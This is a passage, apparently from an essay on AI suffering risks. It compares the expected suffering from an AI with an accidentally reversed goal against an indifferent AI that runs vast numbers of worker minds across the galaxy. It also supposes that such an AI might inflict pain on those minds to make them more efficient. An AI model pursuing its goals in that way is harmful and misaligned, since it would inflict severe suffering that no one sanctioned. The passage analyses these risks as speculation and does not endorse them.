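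The participants who discussed the 2019 accident gave figures of one in 30,000 and less than one in a million. If the first is right, the reversed goal would account for over 3,000 times as much expected suffering as the workers. The second sets no lower limit, so either could account for more, and nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion.

The comparison also depends on how much energy the indifferent AI spends on minds. If its workers used a tenth of the galaxy's energy, there would be 10^41 of them, and their slight unhappiness would add up to −10^38, the same total as the torment caused by the reversed AI. Someone who rejects simple totals would still regard the torment as far worse. But an indifferent AI could also cause severe suffering if pain made its workers more efficient, even without understanding human values or bearing anyone ill will.
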